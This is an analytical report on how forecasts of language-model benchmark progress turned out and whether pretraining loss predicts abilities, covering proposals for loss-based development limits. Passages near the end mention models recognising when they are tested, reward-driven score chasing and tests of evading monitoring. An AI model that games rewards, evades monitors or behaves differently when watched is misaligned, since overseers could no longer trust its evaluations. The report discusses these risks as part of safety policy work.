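The main exception was mathematics, where the boundary kept rising. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Pretraining a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs. The 54 per cent boundary for that much compute was estimated from models of different periods combined, so a developer who relied on it would badly underestimate what a recent model could reach.

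## How have public forecasts of language model progress turned out?

Published forecasts of what language models would score on tests by a given date have more often been too low than too high. The largest errors came in 2022, when scores on mathematics and exam questions rose far above what forecasters thought likely. Forecasts for 2025 were closer, with some too high and others too low. Most of these forecasters knew little about how developers would train the next models, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results from its own trial runs.

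In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind of the best score that any system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores the second round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events in general). *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extends past trends to January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people that the newsletter AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The last row of the table uses *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.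 It updates a trend that METR first published in March 2025.

"Too slow" means that the forecaster expected too little progress.

| Forecast | Measure and date | Predicted | Actual | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | Too slow |
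| Hypermind, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Specialists, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Cybench (hacking competitions), January 2026 | 66% | 82% | Too slow |
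| Pimpale and colleagues | RE-Bench (AI research problems; experts score 1), January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
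| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| METR's seven-month doubling | Length of task the best model completes half the time, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | About 12 hours | Too slow |

### Mathematics and exam questions, 2021 to 2023

The least accurate forecast was for MATH, a set of competition problems. When the Hypermind forecasters began, the best model solved 6.9 per cent of the problems. They expected 52 per cent by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent on 30 June 2022, nearly three years earlier.

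The timing exaggerates the miss for 2022, though. Google published Minerva's score on the forecast's cutoff date. If it had published a day later, the best score at the cutoff would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high.

Faster growth in compute does not explain the misses on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt and his colleagues, who created MATH, had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and wrote that substantial progress would need better methods. Minerva used several: further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, written-out reasoning, and a majority vote among many answers. Chinchilla held the MMLU record, and its advantage over Gopher did not come from more compute. A forecaster who knew every laboratory's training budget in advance would probably still have predicted scores that were too low.

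The forecasters were also overconfident, since both results fell outside their 90 per cent ranges. The prize money came to only about $80 per participant for each test, which may have limited their effort, but low effort can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's score was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast. The Hypermind forecasters did overestimate progress on another test, expecting 70.4 per cent accuracy on images altered to fool a classifier, while the best system reached 66.6 per cent.

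Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and did well. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Steinhardt had publicly called their median of 72.5 per cent too low, because combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would give about 74. They had another month to take this into account, so their caution looks like a mistake rather than bad luck. GPT-4 then scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU with ordinary few-shot prompting, and Steinhardt credits most of that gain to scale.

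Steinhardt also made a rough guess at where the 18-point gain on MATH came from. He attributed about 11 points to GPT-4's size, its larger amount of training data and a better balance between the two, and another 8 to fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions. OpenAI had intended this fine-tuning only to make the model's solutions easier to divide into steps. He subtracted a point because OpenAI had fine-tuned on less mathematical text than Google. He had listed most of these improvements in advance but expected only some of them to happen.

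### Specialists and superforecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the scores that models later achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Specialists gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Giving 25 per cent to something that then happens is not much of an error, since events given that probability should happen a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad result is much harder to excuse. A change in training method probably explains part of that error, because developers began large-scale training of reasoning models only after the tournament.

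Some of the superforecasters' caution came from out-of-date information. In the first round, they gave a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 per cent. Minerva had reached 50.3 per cent at about the time they answered, and Steinhardt thinks they had not taken it into account. Their later forecasts were much higher.

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend. This is weak evidence that extrapolation works best for AI, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from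 the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

### Extending the trends

Pimpale and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to forecast progress by fitting a curve instead of relying on judgment. In one, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used GPT-3's results to project how larger models would score on SuperGLUE and other language tests. The projection wasn't tied to dates, so it can't be scored in the table. It also assumed few-shot prompting. T5 had nearly matched people on SuperGLUE a year earlier through fine-tuning, so anyone who read the projection as a forecast of the best score by any method would have expected high scores too late.

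In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) related training compute to results on BIG-bench. He could predict the average over many tasks but not the scores on individual ones. Gadre and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller models.

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. Their method has two steps:

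rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating is a model's Elo score, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants.

They tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for predicting scores directly from compute. Replacing the Elo rating with a measure of general ability like Ruan and colleagues' reduced the error to 8.2 points, but some frontier models lacked the necessary test results. Some of these tests were of forecasts only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

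The starting score depended heavily on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set of tools and 62.2 per cent with the best public setup. They therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54 per cent for simple agents and 87 per cent for the best ones. Epoch AI gives 80.9 per cent as the best score at the end of 2025, so the second forecast was about 6 points too high. We can't use that score to check the first forecast, which applies only to agents with similarly simple tools.

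The same method underestimated progress on Cybench and RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might, because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predated reasoning training like that of OpenAI's o1. Elicitation probably contributed too. They noted that few people had yet tried to get high scores on Cybench. Their RE-Bench forecast used METR's results for eight models, which METR had made little effort to improve. The score of 1.13, by contrast, is the best reported and covers only five of the seven problems. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

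One forecast was that agents would match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 per cent range of August 2025 to May 2033. Agents did so about a year early, within that range.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest updated its survey after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. The respondents' median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, whereas the fitted curve fell short. Knowing about the change in training method may have helped them. But on Cybench they missed by more than the curve did. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

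The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because many expected them to climb quickly to the test's practical limit. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the test's problems are probably faulty. Epoch AI found that 87 per cent of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested, but no single model came close to solving that many.

Their largest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure, at the top of the range of growth that many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent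 did. Respondents were nearly right about test scores, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about an hour, so on that trend the best model a year later would have reached about 3.3 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had first put at 14.5. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours, so the size of the miss is very uncertain, but even the low end is above the trend.

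According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

Part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because it lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could exaggerate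 progress around 2024, when the best models were passing through the easy range, but it can't explain the later growth from one hour to twelve.

The estimated growth rate has changed less under reanalysis than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

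Forecasters kept giving too much weight to the slower trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within a month or so, the author thought the forecast was too low. An early version of Claude Mythos reportedly reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so it may be impossible to score the forecast precisely. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

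*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in the Indian Express, summarises an 11-week METR investigation, which found that the company's scores on a composite index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Faster growth in compute was not the cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The 1.9 estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

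Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts now greatly overestimate the pace of progress. He compares extensions of METR's trend, and the scenario *AI 2027*, with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI's work inside those companies. The tasks that AI could complete there were far shorter than predicted. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Everyday research is messier than METR's tasks, so these findings are evidence against using the trend to predict useful work, but not against forecasts of METR's own measurements.

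### A test that went from under 1 per cent to 100

Scores on a new test can rise too fast for anyone to establish a trend. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. At launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

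Those two scores came from the same model, so the difference between them is due to elicitation. The rise from under 1 per cent to 70.3 per cent came with newer models, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to compute, training methods or special attention to a well-known test. A forecaster in March had only scores near zero to extrapolate from.

### Which forecasts people publish and score

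The way these forecasts were selected probably makes forecasters as a group look too cautious. Researchers like to ask about tests that current models fail. A score of 7 per cent can rise a long way but can hardly fall, so the largest possible misses are all underestimates. Forecasters are also predicting the best result by anyone, which a single team with a good idea can raise. People have more reason to write about a forecast after a surprise, and the same few surprises can appear in many retrospectives. Minerva's result, for example, showed that both the Hypermind forecasts and the superforecasters' opening forecasts were too low.

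The forecasters are also a selected group. Most of AI Digest's respondents came through its newsletter and social media posts, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence of what a typical researcher would have predicted. Steinhardt also found that experts did better in formal forecasts than he had expected from their casual remarks, perhaps because they put more effort into the formal forecasts.

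Results from a broader set of questions are less one-sided. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance, and Prieto saw no clear pattern in the biggest misses, though he doubted that some of the questions had much to do with AI progress. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions, quoted in a comment on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred.

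## Does a smooth loss curve tell us what a model will be able to do?

The pretraining loss covers a whole body of text rather than one particular test, and it follows a much smoother curve than most benchmark scores do. Some researchers therefore treat it as a general gauge of how capable models are becoming. Critics have so far been right that nobody can translate a given loss into a list of abilities, although a lower loss has usually meant a stronger base model.

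### The 2021 exchange about GPT-3

In late 2021, Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, joined an online discussion of how suddenly AI might change the world. He posted a chart of past results on Penn Treebank, a set of newspaper text that researchers had long used to compare language models. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by one or two years of ordinary progress. Barnett concluded that a competent observer in 2018 could have extended the trend and expected a model with about GPT-3's score before long.

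Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had argued that larger models would keep improving, replied that the chart did not show what a model could do at a given loss. In Gwern's example, a model with a loss of 0.80 bits per character is useful and one at 0.90 is nearly useless, but the loss figures don't explain why. Gwern listed other things that nobody could predict from the chart: the loss at which a model could break into computers, the size at which it would start learning from a few examples, and the revenue that a further 0.01-bit reduction would bring. In 2015, people at OpenAI could not have said that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters, even if they had faith in scaling.

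Gwern also suggested that the loss may be so smooth because it is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped improvements, which average out. A large improvement in one skill may barely change the average. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and learning the skill raises the probability of those tokens from 1 per cent to 90. The loss on each of them falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. A drop of 0.15 in the average could come from learning more than 300 such skills, and the curve would look the same whichever ones they were.

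Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, agreed with Gwern. He cared about smooth curves only where someone knew how they related to a model's abilities. He wrote that even if the world ended, a person looking back might find smooth trends underneath, but that a forecaster could use those trends in advance only after watching the same history on a few other planets.

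Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued that AI's effects would build up along visible trends. He offered to predict revenue, jobs and benchmark scores, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else measurable if those were the wrong quantities. Yudkowsky thought the important milestones were hard to define even in hindsight. For example, GPT-3 became useful through prompting alone, and few people would have known how to write that into a bet beforehand.

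They disagreed less than the tone suggested. Gwern and Christiano both thought GPT-3's main lesson was that the trends had continued when many people expected them to break. Barnett accepted that some abilities, perhaps including arithmetic, jump while the loss falls smoothly, though he expected such cases to be rare. Nobody in the discussion had a table that matched losses to abilities. They mainly disagreed about whether the most important abilities will first appear, in weaker form, in something people already measure. Christiano's trends give some warning if those weaker forms appear, but otherwise a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still miss the arrival of the most important abilities.

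Another participant gave Elo ratings in Go as an example of a useful trend. Both programs and human professionals have these ratings, so the human level can be drawn as a line on the same chart. If a program's rating climbs steadily from 600 points below a champion's to 600 above, its expected score against the champion rises from 3 per cent to 24 per cent at 200 points below, 76 per cent at 200 above, and finally 97 per cent. The change from losing to winning is quick, but anyone with the chart could have predicted when it would happen. Penn Treebank had no such line to mark where a model would be able to write a working program or run a business.

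Barnett found it a little suspicious that the sudden changes always seemed to be in abilities nobody could measure. Some evidence supported him. A Google study of chatbots had found that human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. But arithmetic performance is easy to measure, and it did jump. One person replied that developers enlarge their models in big steps, so even a gradual improvement can be half complete by the time anyone tests the next model. The same person argued that a reliable way to predict abilities from scale would be so valuable that the lack of any sign of one suggested nobody had it.

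When Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many jumps come from the scoring rule, a reader reposted Gwern's comment in response. The two arguments are only partly about the same thing, because a better scoring rule can reveal steady progress on an existing test, while Gwern was also complaining about abilities that had no test.

### Expecting surprises in general

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that both sides of the 2021 argument are true of the same systems. Loss improves predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent.

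They were most worried that predictable returns encourage companies to invest in larger models even though it is hard to predict what those models will be able to do. Users can also type anything they like, so a developer may release a model without having discovered everything it can do. On this account, the smooth curve adds to the danger because it reassures investors more than it reassures safety researchers.

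Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) that increases in scale can produce new kinds of behavior, an idea he took from the physicist Philip Anderson's slogan "more is different". For example, uranium starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Machine learning had already produced changes of this kind, such as the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Steinhardt thought researchers should expect more. He wanted people to take some unfamiliar risks seriously even if existing models showed no sign of them.

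Steinhardt's uranium comparison is a good reason to leave room in a forecast for surprises, but it doesn't help anyone choose which surprise to prepare for. Physicists could calculate a critical mass from measurements on small samples, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting the scale at which a language model will acquire a given skill.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

For most of this period, outsiders had few loss figures for frontier models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onward in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training.

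The table lists the losses for which Pachocki names an ability. The third column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Making good use of written-out reasoning |
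| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not named |

The typical probability of the next token rose by only about ten percentage points between a chatbot and a system that settles open questions in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He also says that he does not know which abilities will come next and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted where each ability would fall on the chart.

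This comes close to conceding Gwern's point, five years later and from someone with far better data. The mathematics case is the most striking because people already knew which ability to look for and how to test it. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but it began getting results only when it switched to the model at 0.76. Giving weaker models parts of a worked solution can sometimes show how close they are to success, but this doesn't work for open problems, which have no worked solution.

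The evidence also doesn't establish 0.76 as the threshold. OpenAI had much more success with one model than with its predecessor, so the change could have come anywhere between their two losses. The newer model may also have had better reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts it shows that lower loss caused the gain in mathematical ability, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Loss and mathematical ability would be correlated even if much of the gain had other causes.

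Pachocki thinks that if mathematics could change so suddenly, pretraining research could too, and that AI might produce many fundamental advances there as soon as 2027. The losses of OpenAI's models already fell steeply in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. His forecast for 2027 is based on an analogy with mathematics and does not follow from the loss curve. He acknowledges that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

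### A limit based on the loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of auditing models to work less well as the loss falls, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, he has not proposed a figure for the first limit or a date.

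Part of the case for such a limit is that abilities are unpredictable. A test for hacking skill can trigger a pause only over hacking, while a limit on a general measure might stop development in time even if the dangerous ability is one nobody has thought of. But the same unpredictability makes it hard to choose the number, because someone who cannot say whether an ability will appear at 0.72 or 0.66 has no principled reason to set the limit at 0.70.

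Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure:

1. Developers use different training data and different test texts, so their figures are hard to compare.
2. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
3. It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Written-out reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
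4. Nobody knows the floor of the loss.

The last weakness is more serious than it sounds, because Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.3, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15 per cent of the avoidable loss. With a floor of 0.6, the same step would remove 44 per cent. A regulator who saw only the two losses could not tell whether the improvement was modest or very large.

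A related objection applies to every attempt to plot capability as a single number. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares log-loss to a person's reaction time. Reaction time is related to intelligence, but equal changes in one don't correspond to equal changes in the other. Likewise, equal drops in loss may not be equal gains in ability. The essay describes a similar problem with composite indices of benchmark scores, whose intervals depend on their builders' assumptions. A smooth curve on one of these scales is therefore weak evidence that ability is growing smoothly.

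### Better models at the same loss

The third weakness on Pachocki's list has drawn the strongest criticism. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In that time models went from struggling with many school mathematics problems to working through hard ones at length. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

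Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, gave the company's answer on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was less enthusiastic about using loss as a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

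The Chinese news site ITHome gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They pair each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

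The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both conventional chat models, without the long reasoning training of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to rank models reasonably well when their later training is similar. But GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, and their scores differ by 22 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

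Pachocki could reply that the training behind o1 and o3 only brought out abilities already latent in the base model. He describes post-training as targeted elicitation, and says that GPT-4's skill with written-out reasoning motivated the work that led to reasoning models. The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. Even if he is right, the loss would indicate a potential that developers might need years to uncover. In 2023, someone who knew GPT-4's exact loss would still have had to guess what reinforcement learning would do with a similar model.

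Kaplan has other worries about a limit. A cap on pretraining alone could push developers who have to meet a target to rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue goals its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger pretrained models have recently shown less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that these figures are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

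He would rather combine several measures, including capability indices measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also favours outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model internally to build the next one. This combination would catch a model like o3, which a loss limit would miss. A capability index covers only the skills in its benchmarks, however, so there is good reason to use a loss limit as well, since it can detect abilities that nobody has tested.

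Google's preferred approach also relies on testing. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of cybersecurity, biological risk and deception. The body would update its tests every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown. The proposal came four months before Pachocki's essay, so it is an alternative rather than a reply. PYMNTS also cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that low perplexity does not prove that a model's statements are accurate.

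### Comparing the figures

Even OpenAI's own series may not be entirely consistent. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's tokenizer uses longer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict. Suppose it needs 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code. A model that used it and predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with GPT-4's tokenizer. Some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 could therefore come from the change of tokenizer. The change could not explain the differences among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, assuming they all use the newer tokenizer.

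Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem for ranking models, because they are all tested on the same easy and hard passages. But it makes a bend in the curve harder to interpret, since a few thousand files from one company may favour certain kinds of improvement.

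The choice of code also matters. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor indicator of their general ability. A model trained on more code could likewise improve on this test without getting better at medicine or law. He suggests that general text would be a fairer basis for comparing older models with newer ones, but he reported the figures for code because OpenAI now relies on them most.

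Microsoft has shown that models from two companies can be compared fairly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and obtained a loss of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said was close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman noted that this was a special case and that laboratories with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. They would also need a test set that none of them had trained on.

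Anthropic's curve does not meet these conditions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The shapes are enough to check whether both companies' pretraining sped up at about the same time, but not to enforce a common limit.

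### What the loss is useful for

Loss has clear advantages over compute, the other general measure that outsiders often use. In 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says people tend to overestimate how much compute Claude models need. According to the report, most of those released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less. Judging these models by their training compute would have underrated them, whereas loss reflects better data and methods as well as more compute.

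The loss curve can also give a developer early notice of a coming change. The same report describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a sharply lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on capability. A laboratory that sees such a drop during pretraining has good reason to run more safety tests before anyone uses the model, even if it cannot predict what the tests will find.

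One participant in the 2021 discussion defended loss curves on much the same grounds, comparing them to the falling cost of transistors. People could see from that trend that computing still had a long way to go, and those who took it seriously were better prepared than those who ignored it, even though it did not predict the iPhone or that cheap chips would replace simple mechanical switches. This is a reasonable defence of using the curve to guide investment. It is less reassuring for safety, where the particular ability matters, because a company that expects only "something big" does not know whether to hire biologists or security engineers.

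Microsoft's MAI-2 Base and the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol were made by different companies at about the same time and have similar losses on the same text. Giving both the same post-training and comparing their abilities would show how much a model's loss determines what it can do. If only one could solve open mathematics problems, the figure of 0.76 would seem much more likely to reflect OpenAI's methods than language models in general.

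Laboratories could also record, before each large run, which abilities they expect at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is a start, but almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it. A forecast that named an ability, a test and a range of losses could turn out to be wrong, and the results of a few such forecasts would show whether anyone can predict abilities from the loss curve.
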